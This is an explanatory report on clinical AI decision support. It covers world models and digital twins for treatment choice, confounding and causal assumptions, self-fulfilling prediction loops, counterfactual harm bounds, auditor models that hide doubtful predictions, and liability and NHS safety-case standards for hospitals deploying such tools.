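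Searching for the lowest predicted risk also creates a bias. Fan and colleagues warn that it tends to find options whose risk the model underestimates. Suppose ten treatment combinations would each leave a patient with a 40 percent risk of death, and the model's estimates contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The lowest of the ten estimates will average about 32 percent, so a treatment no better than the others would appear to the doctor to have an eight-point advantage.

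### A digital twin tested inside itself

A digital twin is a virtual counterpart of one patient that software updates as new data arrive, and it can use a world model for its predictions. *Treatment Response Optimized Clinical Decision Support AI System via Digital Twin Simulation* (Qin, Sood and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital twin system for ovarian cancer built from the records of 587 patients and 2,552 treatments. The system chooses among 47 treatment combinations and excludes any that doctors rarely gave to similar patients. When five copies of its scoring network give conflicting scores, it requests a clinician's input.

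For the test patients, the system's choices earned a simulated benefit score of 33.26, compared with 14.06 for the next best algorithm. But Qin and colleagues calculated these scores by running each algorithm inside the twin, so any error in the twin also affected the scores. The system requested clinician input in about 40 percent of the ovarian cancer cases, and a previously trained outcome model supplied it in place of a real clinician.

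Every algorithm passed all the safety checks, including the ones that scored worst. For ovarian cancer, the checks confirmed, for example, a valid cancer stage, an age between 18 and 90 and adequate general fitness, which are of little use for identifying a dangerous combination. The twin also limits the change in any reading to 5 percent of its range per step. This keeps long simulations stable but prevents the twin from simulating a sudden collapse.

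The system's first choice matched the recorded treatment in all five example patients, although two of them had a tumor at follow-up. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured differences between patients may bias the system and that it has not been validated externally or prospectively.

### Counterfactual timelines in Tokyo

Akagi, Seki and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data*, treat a medical record as a sequence of entries, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and test results. Their model predicts the next entry from all the earlier ones, much as an LLM predicts the next word. They trained it on more than 400 million entries from the records of 340,659 patients at the University of Tokyo Hospital, dating from 2011 to 2022.

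They then edited the records of 195 COVID-19 admissions from 2023, raising the patient's age, creatinine or C-reactive protein (a blood marker of inflammation), and generated 256 possible seven-day futures for each version. More patients died in the simulations with higher creatinine or C-reactive protein. Prescriptions of remdesivir, an antiviral drug, rose with C-reactive protein and fell with creatinine, which fits the advice at the time to use the drug cautiously in patients with poor kidney function. Adding 15 years to a patient's age increased simulated deaths but had no consistent effect on remdesivir use or long stays.

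The remdesivir result shows that the model learned how doctors prescribe as well as how COVID-19 progresses. Both matter for forecasting a hospital stay, but a doctor comparing treatments has to separate them. Raising creatinine in a record also describes a different, sicker patient, so it does not show what would happen if a treatment changed the original patient's creatinine.

Akagi and colleagues did not simulate different treatments. They explain that doing so would require causal modeling and that researchers have no widely accepted way to evaluate such predictions.

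### Why an effective drug can look harmful

The difficulty is confounding. In an invented example, a hospital has records of 200 patients with the same disease, half severe cases and half mild. Doctors gave a drug mainly to the severe cases.

| | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Mild | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All | 33 of 100 (33%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

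Overall, patients who got the drug died almost twice as often, yet they did better among both severe and mild cases. The raw rates of 33 and 18 percent are p(death | treatment), the share of patients who died among those who happened to get each treatment. A doctor choosing a treatment needs p(death | do(treatment)), the share who would die if doctors gave that treatment to everyone. To estimate it, a statistician weights the death rates for severe and mild cases by their shares of all 200 patients:

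with the drug: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%

without the drug: 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%.

This is called standardization. The raw rate of 33 percent is also an average of the 40 and 5 percent rates, but it weights severe cases at 80 percent, their share of the treated patients.

A model given only each patient's treatment would predict a death rate of 33 percent with the drug and 18 percent without it. Those predictions would be correct for new patients as long as doctors kept prescribing in the same way. A hospital that used them to choose treatments would withhold the drug, which prevents 7.5 deaths per 100 patients.

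### The assumptions behind a simulated treatment

The standardized figures are themselves correct only under certain assumptions. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories*, explain when the main ones fail in practice:

- Exchangeability means that, among patients with the same recorded history, those who got the drug and those who did not had the same prospects to begin with. It fails if doctors act on something they did not record, such as frailty or a family's wishes.
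- Positivity means that patients with every kind of history had some chance of getting each treatment. It fails if a protocol sends everyone above a certain creatinine level to dialysis, because the records then contain no similar patients without dialysis.
- Consistency means that the treatment is well defined, so that "the drug" in the records has the same dose and timing as the drug the doctor is considering.

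A hospital can check positivity by counting similar patients under each treatment, but it cannot test exchangeability with the same records, because they may omit relevant differences between patients. In the example, 25 of the 100 severe patients could have been frail without anyone recording it.

| Severe patients | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Frail | 6 of 10 (60%) | 9 of 15 (60%) |
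| Not frail | 26 of 70 (37%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |

The totals for severe patients are still 32 of 80 and 10 of 20, but the drug now has no effect on the frail patients among them and harms the others. Standardizing by frailty as well as severity gives overall death rates of about 24 percent with the drug and 20 percent without it, so the conclusion reverses again. Some of these groups are very small, but if nobody had recorded frailty, a thousand times as many records in the same proportions would give the same misleading answer.

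CLARITY is vulnerable to this problem. Ding and colleagues list age, sex, tumor markers and treatment history among its clinical inputs, but not how well the patient can manage daily life, which strongly influences which treatments oncologists offer. Doctors also tend to reserve certain drugs for tumors that have come back. A model that does not fully account for this will associate those drugs with early death.

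Even the fact that a test was ordered can distort a model's predictions. Fan and colleagues cite a study of 272 common laboratory tests, which found that for 86 percent of them, survival was associated with whether a doctor had ordered the test. Doctors order tests when they are worried, so a model may learn as much from the order as from the result.

Repeated treatment makes the effect of each treatment harder to estimate. In sepsis, fluid given now changes the patient's blood pressure, which influences the next dose of vasopressor. Because blood pressure is both a result of one treatment and a reason for another, adjusting for it in the usual way can remove part of the fluid's effect. A statistical method called the g-formula avoids this by predicting each step in order under a chosen series of treatments. Fan and colleagues point out that a world model's rollout can perform the same calculation.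 The rollout can therefore give a valid causal answer, but only if the g-formula's assumptions hold and the model predicts each step correctly. Otherwise it reproduces how doctors chose patients for treatment in the past.

### How an accurate prediction can make care worse

A model that only predicts risk can also do harm once doctors act on it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a cancer center that wants to spare dying patients unnecessary radiotherapy. The center builds an accurate model of six-month survival and then gives radiotherapy only to patients with a good prognosis. Patients with fast-growing tumors have a worse prognosis, so the center stops treating them, even though their tumors respond better to radiotherapy. As a result, it treats only patients whom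 radiotherapy does not help.

The table uses invented numbers to show why monitoring could miss this. Each row has 100 patients, and the center treated all of them before it introduced the model.

| Tumor | Survivors before the model | Survivors after the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing | 40 | 20 |
| Slow-growing | 70 | 70 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the model's area under the curve rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the difference between the two kinds of patient has grown. A hospital that tracked only this measure would conclude that the model had improved.

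Calibration, the match between predicted and actual percentages, would change here, since the model predicted that 40 percent of patients with fast-growing tumors would survive and only 20 percent did. But good calibration doesn't prove benefit either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if doctors previously treated everyone or no one, a model that stays perfectly calibrated after its introduction has not affected outcomes. Either it changed no treatment, or it changed treatment only where treatment made no difference.

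A beneficial model can likewise appear to get worse. If doctors give preventive drugs to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of those patients will have one, and the predictions will look wrong. A hospital that withdrew the model for this reason would harm its patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this might explain results like the Michigan test of the Epic Sepsis Model, but the model's dependence on clinicians' own actions is a simpler explanation for the Michigan result.

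The effect can also build up over time. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 percent. People with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant might fall below that limit. Without ECMO, more of them would die, which would seem to confirm the prediction. If ECMO improved enough to save them, the hospital would not find out, because it would have stopped using ECMO on such patients.

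### Counterfactual harm

A hospital can also estimate how often advice turns a correct decision into a wrong one, without predicting what any treatment does to a patient. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) count a system as harmful in a case if the user would have decided correctly alone but decides wrongly with the system. A hospital can apply this definition before any clinician sees the advice, because it starts with decisions people made without the system.

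The researchers study a system that gives users a shortlist of possible answers and requires them to choose one. Nobody can observe the same person deciding the same case both with and without the shortlist, so the researchers assume counterfactual monotonicity, meaning that someone who picks the right answer from a longer list would also pick it from any shorter list that still includes it. Under this assumption, the system does harm only when the user would have been right without the shortlist and the shortlist leaves out the right answer.

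A hospital can count such cases. Suppose it has 1,000 past cases with a confirmed diagnosis, and its doctors were right in 800 of them without help. If it runs the software on all 1,000 and the shortlist omits the correct diagnosis in 30 of those 800, the estimated harm is 30 in 1,000, or 3 percent.

If that is too high, the hospital can make the software list more options. The software ranks all diagnoses by probability and includes those above a cutoff, so a lower cutoff gives a longer list and less harm. A list of every possible diagnosis does no harm, but it also gives no help. To keep average harm below a chosen bound α, the hospital uses the highest cutoff at which

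(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of past cases and k is the number of harmful ones among them. With 1,000 cases and a bound of 1 percent, k can be at most 9. This method, conformal risk control, guarantees the bound on average for new cases from the same population, provided monotonicity holds.

Monotonicity may fail in a hospital, since a shortlist could persuade a doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis they would otherwise have dismissed. Straitouri and colleagues therefore also consider a weaker assumption, which requires only that shorter lists containing the right answer do not make people less accurate on average. Researchers can test this assumption in an experiment. If it holds, then when the right answer is on the list, the system cannot cause more errors than it corrects, and it can correct only decisions that doctors would have got wrong without it. In the example, if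 the shortlist includes the right diagnosis in 150 of the 200 cases the doctors got wrong, the true harm lies between 3 and 18 percent. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that this range is often wide.

The researchers tested the method on people identifying everyday objects in blurry pictures, including 2,751 participants who used shortlists. The method usually kept harm below the bound, but when the bound was 1 percent, the settings that made people most accurate overall caused more harm than it allowed. A hospital may therefore have to accept more errors in total if it wants the system to cause fewer errors in decisions that would have been right without it.

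The method would need several changes for clinical use. It counts every wrong answer equally, although missing meningitis is far worse than missing a cold. Severity ratings like NOHARM's could supply weights. An average harm of 1 percent could mean 10 percent in a group that makes up a tenth of patients, with none among the rest. Advisory-only operation lets a doctor go outside the shortlist, which could reduce the harm when the list is wrong. It could also reduce the gain in accuracy, because part of that gain comes from restricting the user's choice.

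### Suppressing doubtful predictions

Software can also withhold advice case by case. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) trained a second model, called an auditor, to identify predictions that were likely to be wrong or uncertain, and hid those from the clinician. They used emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center and a Boston hospital. At triage, the AI predicted death or transfer to intensive care, and at discharge it predicted a return within 30 days.

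Brown and colleagues took the original human decisions from the records and used rules to simulate how clinicians would respond to the AI, so no clinician took part. The simulated clinicians changed a decision only if the AI predicted a worse outcome than they had. In those cases, they always changed it for patients who were elderly, took many medications, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint, and changed it 20 percent of the time for everyone else. The table gives areas under the curve, with the best of three auditing methods in the last column.

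| Task | Clinician alone | AI alone | All predictions shown | Doubtful ones hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.917 |

Hiding doubtful predictions lost about half or more of the improvement at triage, where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. At discharge, where the clinicians were more accurate, it prevented most of the damage that the AI's advice would have done, but a hospital could have prevented that damage by not installing the discharge model. Clinicians who saw only the remaining predictions did less than one point better at Vanderbilt, and one point worse in Boston, than clinicians working alone.

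The discharge figures also need caution because the recorded outcome may partly overlap with the clinician's decision to admit or discharge. The records counted about half of patients as returning within 30 days, which seems high, and clinicians' decisions predicted these returns remarkably well. At triage, a warning about a patient who got urgent care and recovered would count as mistaken, the same kind of error as in the heart attack example.

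The simulated clinicians never considered whether a prediction made sense, so the study cannot show how often real clinicians would catch the same mistakes. It also leaves out how clinicians interpret the absence of a warning. A doctor who sees no warning may assume the patient is safe, although the auditor may have hidden a correct one. Brown and colleagues add that clinicians might come to place too much trust in the predictions they do see, especially if the hospital does not update the auditor as its patients change. The researchers trained the auditor on the AI's predictions for patients the AI had already learned from, and the AI probably makes fewer and different mistakes on those patients than on new ones.

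Hiding a correct warning never counts as counterfactual harm, because the doctor would have had no warning without the system either. An auditor that hid every prediction would score perfectly on this measure. A hospital that suppresses advice therefore also has to count the correct warnings it withholds.

### What a prospective test would need

Fan and colleagues screened 1,455 records and found 14 studies that met their strict definition of a medical world model. Most work in the field is retrospective, is limited to one task, or has not reached clinical testing. Before using such a model to choose treatments, a hospital would need evidence that its forecasts are accurate, that it correctly predicts the difference between treatments, and that patients do better when doctors see its advice.

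Forecasts are the easiest to check. Researchers can run a fixed version of the model silently and store its prediction for every treatment option before the doctor chooses one. They can later compare the prediction for the chosen treatment with what happened, and check how often the outcome fell within the model's stated range of uncertainty. This doesn't test the predictions for the other options.

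To test those predictions, researchers need patients whose treatment was decided by chance. They can give the model the starting data from a randomized trial that was not used to build it, then compare the predicted difference between the treatments with the actual one. This checks only averages for groups of patients, because nobody receives both treatments at once. In the invented example, a trial would need about 540 patients in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 30 to 22.5 percent. It would need many more to check whether the model correctly identifies which patients benefit most.

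Correct predictions could still fail to help if doctors ignore them, misread them or follow them in the wrong cases. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomized trial that compares patient outcomes between clinicians with and without access to the model. Brown and colleagues propose three groups, in which clinicians see all the AI's recommendations, only those that pass the auditor, or none. The group without AI is essential because the discharge results suggest that hiding bad advice can appear to improve care even where clinicians would have done as well alone.

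For a system like CLARITY, the trial should measure side effects and quality of life as well as survival. CLARITY chooses the treatment combination with the lowest predicted risk of death, so it could recommend one with severe side effects for a very small gain in survival.

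## Whether AI should recommend or only inform, and who is liable

Software that predicts how a patient would fare under each treatment can show a doctor the predictions alone or turn them into a recommendation. The choice affects how doctors decide, and possibly whom a court holds liable if the patient is harmed. A British project, Shared CAIRE (Shared Care AI Role Evaluation), tried both approaches with clinicians from the National Health Service (NHS). Its researchers concluded that, for now, AI should give clinicians information without recommendations. Clinicians generally preferred this, but the project did not test whether it is safer for patients. Much of the researchers' argument also depends on British liability law.

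### Six versions of a consultation

*Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) describes simulated consultations between 21 clinicians and actors playing patients. Diabetes doctors had to decide whether a patient should start insulin, and obstetric doctors whether to advise a caesarean section. The researchers compared six versions of the consultation.

| Version | What the AI does | What the clinician does |
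|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Nothing | Talks with the patient and decides |
| Prevalent | Recommends a treatment based on the electronic record | Talks with the patient, then accepts or replaces the recommendation |
| Information only | Shows relevant numbers and predictions | Talks with the patient and decides |
| Recommendation with information | Shows the numbers and a recommendation | Talks with the patient and decides |
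| Conversation, for efficiency | Talks with the patient and agrees on a decision | Signs off or arranges an ordinary consultation |
| Conversation, for quality | Talks with the patient, then passes on the conversation and a recommendation | Talks with the patient and decides |

The researchers simulated the AI by writing its outputs in advance and displaying them in a mock hospital record system. Each specialty had three cases. The AI's recommendation agreed with clinical guidance in one case and conflicted with it in another. In the third, the right answer was unclear and the AI offered only one of the possible treatments. Each clinician worked through all three cases, with a different version for each, and gave interviews afterwards.

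### What clinicians and patients preferred

Clinicians liked the information-only version because it saved them from looking up figures, such as the risk of uterine rupture during labor, and gave them something to show the patient. They objected that a recommendation alone made a complicated decision look "black and white" and ignored factors such as a mother's trauma from an earlier birth. Some found the AI's conversations with patients too long to read. When the AI had already agreed on a decision with the patient, every clinician still chose to see the patient.

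The actors did not rank the versions. Most did not mind if the clinician didn't mention the AI, though some wanted to be told about it for major decisions. Clinicians did not mention it in 41 of 53 consultations, but the 53 appear to include some without any AI.

The evidence for the clinicians' preference is weak. *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* supports it with quotations but gives no count, and each clinician tried only three of the six versions. The comparison also favored the information-only version, because the recommendation was wrong or incomplete in two of the three cases. Some clinicians may have disliked those particular recommendations more than the idea of receiving one.

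Some of the doctors' discomfort came from good advice. One doctor felt "slightly under pressure" to start a truck driver on insulin and would otherwise have continued with lifestyle changes. The researchers say the AI's advice in this case agreed with clinical guidance, yet they present the doctor's reaction as a sign of undue deference. The pressure could have improved the patient's care, provided the doctor still considered what the patient wanted.

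Outside clinicians also reviewed transcripts of the consultations. They agreed with the outcome in 73 percent of their reviews and rated 10 percent of consultations below expectations. The researchers did not report these ratings separately for each version, so the reviews do not show whether clinicians made better decisions with information alone.

Information can mislead too. Clinicians valued the figures because they could not remember them, so they would probably not notice a wrong one. A doctor can compare a recommended treatment with the one they had in mind, but seldom has a percentage in mind to compare with the AI's. Leaving out the recommendation also did not remove all the pressure. One doctor who used the information-only version reported feeling guilty and exposed while disagreeing with its output.

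A hospital can also turn information into a recommendation without changing the software. If the hospital's protocol requires antibiotics for patients above a certain sepsis score, the score is in effect an instruction to treat. *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* warns hospitals against doing this by accident.

### Predicting the result of the clinician's own plan

None of the six versions showed the clinician what would probably happen under their own plan. The information-only version came closest because it displayed predictions, but the clinician did not enter a plan for it to assess. Penda's tool in Kenya waits for the clinician's plan, but it criticizes the plan instead of predicting the outcome.

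Members of the same team had earlier suggested a design closer to this. In *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) describe a diabetes tool that would predict blood test results or heart attack risk under each treatment option, without recommending any. A doctor could find their own plan among the options and compare it with the others.

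Such a display would still influence the choice. If it put the risk of a heart attack at 10 percent with one drug and 14 percent with another, a doctor who trusted the figures would read it as a recommendation for the first. The predicted difference between the drugs would also have to be correct, and ordinary hospital records are often not enough to establish that. A hospital should therefore demand as much evidence for a table of predicted outcomes as for a recommendation.

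### The liability sink

The project's first recommendation is that AI tools provide only information until the United Kingdom reforms product liability, the law on compensation for defective products. Otherwise, the researchers say, clinicians may become "liability sinks". Lawton and colleagues argue that a clinician can absorb the blame for an AI system's errors, as a heat sink absorbs heat from a component, although other people designed, bought and installed the system. They reason that the clinician does not control the system, does not know how it works, lacks time to check it, and is the easiest person to sue.

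Habli, Lawton and Porter set out the moral side of this in *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020). Many philosophers hold a person responsible for an action only if that person controlled it and understood it and its likely consequences well enough. Someone who fails either condition has an excuse, unless the failure was due to recklessness or negligence. A clinician who accepts or rejects AI advice meets both conditions for that final choice, but did not control how the software reached its advice and usually cannot find out.

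The paper uses the AI Clinician as its example when discussing control. The software does not receive everything a doctor sees, so it could recommend more fluid for a patient who visibly has too much already. The doctor can refuse the dose but cannot correct the reasoning that produced it. This is not the best example of unfair blame, because a doctor who looked at the patient would notice the problem and could reasonably be expected to act on it.

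The premise about knowledge is more convincing. Lawton and colleagues imagine a clinician using a diabetes tool that is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds, without knowing anything about the data behind it. The clinician would see no sign of the error at the bedside, while the developer could have found it by testing the tool on those groups.

*Artificial intelligence in health care* argues that clinicians can either take the time to form their own opinion, in which case the AI adds little, or accept its advice blindly. This overlooks advice that is quick to check, such as a suggested antibiotic that appears in the hospital's guideline. The argument is more persuasive for omissions, which take much longer to find.

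Lawton and colleagues also compare clinicians with Tesla drivers whose Autopilot switched off less than a second before a collision, too late for them to take over. Most doctors have more time than that, so the comparison fits best in emergencies, or in a clinic so busy that a doctor has only seconds to review each recommendation.

### Why patients sue the clinician

The legal premise concerns England and Wales. A patient who sues for negligence has to prove that the clinician's care was substandard and caused the harm. A patient who sues the developer under product liability law has to identify and prove a defect in the software, which may require expensive experts. The relevant statute, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, also predates modern software. Lawton and colleagues list three problems:

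- Software sold without hardware does not appear to count as a product.
- Courts judge whether a product was defective when the maker supplied it, so later updates do not count.
- A maker can defend itself by reference to the state of the art at the time.

The clinician's employer usually pays the damages, because employers are liable for their employees' negligence. But a court must first find the clinician at fault. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that it matters who is liable even if the patient is compensated either way, because a lawsuit harms clinicians personally and professionally even when they pay nothing, and developers who never pay have little financial reason to fix errors.

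A clinician who loses a case can ask the developer to contribute to the damages under a 1978 law, but has to show that the developer was also liable. The developer's contract may exclude such claims. Fotheringham and Smith (2024), in *Accidental injustice*, conclude that English courts would probably hold clinicians solely negligent for harm from software defects. They want lawmakers to consider risk pooling, in which clinicians and developers share the cost of claims through insurance.

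According to *AI Arriving?*, an article by the law firm Capsticks, a 2024 EU directive requires member states, by December 2026, to give patients harmed by AI stronger rights to obtain evidence. The United Kingdom has left the EU and does not have to comply.

### The case for one accountable professional

There is a good argument for keeping responsibility with the clinician. Patients know whom to hold to account, without having to work out which of several companies caused an error. A doctor who must answer for a decision has a reason to check the AI's advice. *Artificial intelligence in health care* accepts that accountability discourages complacency and supports patients' trust. In the Shared CAIRE simulations, every clinician expected to be liable if a patient came to harm, and the actors named the clinician more often than the AI. Regulators can also stop an incompetent doctor from practicing,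 but they have no comparable power over software companies.

Some physicians' representatives say the same. Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion* quotes a speaker who said physicians are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes" and wanted developers to disclose what their tools can and cannot do.

This is a convincing reason for the clinician to answer to the patient, but not for the clinician and the hospital to bear the whole cost. A patient could still bring one claim against one defendant, who would then recover a fair share from the developer. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* proposes something similar, called "clinician responsibility plus", and does not ask for clinicians to be exempt from liability. Accountability improves safety only where the accountable person can catch the error, and how often clinicians stop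 errors varies widely in experiments. For errors that only the developer can find, making the developer liable is a better incentive.

### The American Medical Association's proposal

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, published a brief on liability for clinical AI on 29 October 2026. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the brief divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's view that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against AI harming patients when they have little control over how others develop and install it.

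The brief also criticizes indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, in which one party promises to cover another's losses. A hospital that signs one in a vendor's favor may end up paying for errors in the vendor's software. *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* advises hospitals to think carefully before buying a system that makes recommendations unless the law covers harm from bad ones or the vendor agrees to cover or share the loss.

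A vendor may not need an indemnity. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable because its license agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Advisory-only operation can therefore protect the developer in court. It also helps some US products avoid device regulation because a clinician can review their advice. Other courts may decide differently. The article quotes Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, who says courts around the country are finding that companies which design, train and deploy AI bear responsibility for what it does.

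In November the AMA went further and asked for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It wants claims to go to manufacturers and vendors, and possibly to health systems that require the tool. Its strongest example is a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, because the physician may be unable to verify those inputs.

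The AMA represents the doctors its proposal would protect. If a law blocked claims against doctors while product liability claims remained hard to prove, some injured patients could get no compensation. The AMA also wants developers to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance, which would reduce that risk. Who is protected would also depend on what "as intended" means. If the intended use includes checking the advice, a doctor who approved an obviously dangerous dose should not qualify for protection.

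### Blame for following and blame for overriding

In one Shared CAIRE case, the AI recommended a vaginal birth for a woman whose scar from an earlier caesarean made that unsafe. An obstetric doctor said that following the advice would have been the doctor's own fault, because the scar was in the record. But if a doctor rejects sound advice and the patient comes to harm, the patient's lawyer will ask why, and the software will have a record of the recommendation. When a doctor rightly follows or rightly overrides the AI, there is usually no injury and no lawsuit, so courts mostly see the cases in which the doctor's choice turned out badly. This makes both following and overriding the AI look worse in hindsight.

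Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults, as potential jurors, to assess a doctor whose patient was harmed after the doctor accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation. Accepting advice to give standard care reduced the doctor's risk of liability. Rejecting advice to give nonstandard care, and so giving standard care, did not similarly reduce it. *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* cites the experiment as showing that jurors consider it more reasonable to accept even nonstandard advice than to reject it, which goes beyond that result. Written scenarios are also simpler than a trial, and in England judges decide clinical negligence cases without a jury.

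English law gives clinicians some protection whether they follow or override an AI recommendation. Browne Jacobson's *Damned if they do, damned if they don’t*, a law firm's article, explains that courts judge care by the Bolam test, which a clinician meets if a responsible group of peers would have done the same. The test can therefore protect a doctor who overrides the AI, if respected colleagues would have made the same choice, but not one who follows it and gives a treatment that none of them would have given. Courts have not yet settled how much legal weight an AI recommendation carries, so doctors have to decide without that guidance.

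AI that informs without recommending can still raise concerns about liability. In *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare*, clinicians who would see only a risk score feared that patients or families could sue them for not acting on it or not acting fast enough. One asked what would happen if a high score appeared while they were off sick.

This fear could lead to unsafe care. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* uses the term "algorithmic deference" for following an AI's output even when it is not the best course. Unlike a doctor with automation bias, a doctor who defers may recognize that the advice is poor and follow it anyway, because agreeing with the software seems easier to defend. Training doctors to spot errors would not help in that case. Hospitals can reduce the pressure to defer by stating in writing that they do not expect it and by not treating every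 override as a mistake.

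## The safety case a hospital needs before and after deployment

England has one safety standard for the makers of health IT systems and another for the organizations that use them. Both call for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. A hospital that relies on clinicians to catch an AI's mistakes has to give evidence in its safety case to justify doing so. Most digital tools in English hospitals have no safety case.

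### DCB0129 and DCB0160

The clinical risk management standard DCB0129 applies to makers, and its counterpart DCB0160 applies to the hospitals, primary care organizations and social care providers that deploy their products. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, both standards date from 2009 and their current versions from 2018. They cover clinical decision support whether or not it is a medical device. NHS England says a maker that has followed ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices, still has to complete DCB0129.

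The work is similar under both standards:

1. The organization appoints a clinical safety officer, a clinician with training in digital safety, to oversee the assessment.
2. The officer and colleagues list the hazards in a hazard log and rate each one for the severity of the possible harm and its likelihood.
3. They choose controls, such as a dose limit or staff training, and rate the hazard again to find the remaining risk.
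4. They set out the argument and the evidence in a clinical safety case report.

*Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, 2025) explains that a maker can reuse one safety case for every customer, but each hospital needs its own. For example, the maker of a dosing adviser can test whether the software calculates doses correctly, but only the hospital knows how many doctors cover the unit overnight or how often its monitors send blood pressure readings to the patient record.

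A hospital also can't assume that a regulator has seen proof of benefit. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and published papers for every AI device FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025. Only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Makers may hold unpublished results, so a hospital should ask for them.

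### A legal duty with little enforcement

NHS England calls the standards mandatory, but health and care bodies currently only have to "have regard to" them. Parliament has since strengthened the duty for information standards to "must comply" from 7 July 2025, and from 5 February 2026 the law also allowed that duty to extend to IT providers. But the 2018 versions remain under the old wording, and NHS England expects future revisions to use the new powers.

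Those revisions have been slow. Digital Health's *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* (2024) reported the start of the review in December 2024. NHS England held 11 focus groups between January and July 2025, then ran a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026. Every focus group wanted to keep mandatory standards and identified AI governance as a gap. The groups also wanted stronger monitoring after launch and clearer consequences for organizations that don't comply.

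Oskrochi measured compliance by sending freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organizations in early 2025. The 178 that supplied figures reported 14,747 deployments of digital technology, counting a product once for each organization that used it. Of the deployments with assurance data, 17.3 percent had safety cases under both standards and 70.1 percent had none. The median hospital trust had both safety cases for about a quarter of its tools.

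These figures cover all digital health technology, not just AI, and count documents rather than injuries. The 70.1 percent figure is better supported than the paper's statement that more than 10,000 deployments lack documented assurance, which looks like an extrapolation. That total matches 70.1 percent of all 14,747 deployments, but only 147 organizations, with 9,292 deployments, gave enough information to calculate full compliance.

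Lack of staff is one likely cause. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, an August 2026 press release, reports that trusts had an average of 1.3 full-time safety officers, and that written comments suggested even this overstated the time available. Trusts in the original survey had an average of 107 deployments, so one full-time officer would cover about 82 and have fewer than three working days a year for each. That could be enough time to review an appointment system, but not a dosing adviser's recommendations.

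The follow-up proposes central assessment combined with local risk management, and enforcement by the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services. Central assessment would spare hundreds of organizations from repeating the same work on the same product, but it could not establish how well the staff of a particular unit check the advice.

### A hazard log for a dosing adviser

Suppose a hospital wants to install a sepsis dosing adviser that proposes fluid and vasopressor doses every hour. AMLAS can support a safety case for the adviser's model, but the hospital's case must also cover the ward. The log below uses an invented scale that rates severity from 1 (brief discomfort) to 5 (death) and likelihood from 1 to 5. Each likelihood level is ten times as probable as the one below.

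| | Wrong dose advised | Needed treatment not advised | System unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Someone types a weight of 170 kg for a patient who weighs 70 kg | A blood pressure sensor slips and reads too high | A network fault cuts off the patient's readings |
| Consequence | Too much vasopressor, which can cut blood flow to the bowel and fingers | Low blood pressure continues and damages the kidneys | Staff follow an old recommendation or lose time waiting for a new one |
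| First rating | Severity 5, likelihood 4 | Severity 5, likelihood 4 | Severity 4, likelihood 3 |
| Controls | Upper dose limit in the software; the clinician will check | Hourly manual blood pressure reading; the clinician will check | Screen clears advice after an hour; staff rehearse a written dosing protocol |
| Remaining risk | Severity 5, likelihood 2 | Severity 5, likelihood 3 | Severity 4, likelihood 2 |

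Writing out a specific cause helps expose weak controls. In the first column, the adviser might recommend 0.2 µg per kilogram per minute. That dose is within the limit and looks normal to a doctor, but the pump would deliver 2.4 times the intended amount because the weight is wrong. A better control would compare the new weight with the last one on record and prompt staff to confirm a large change.

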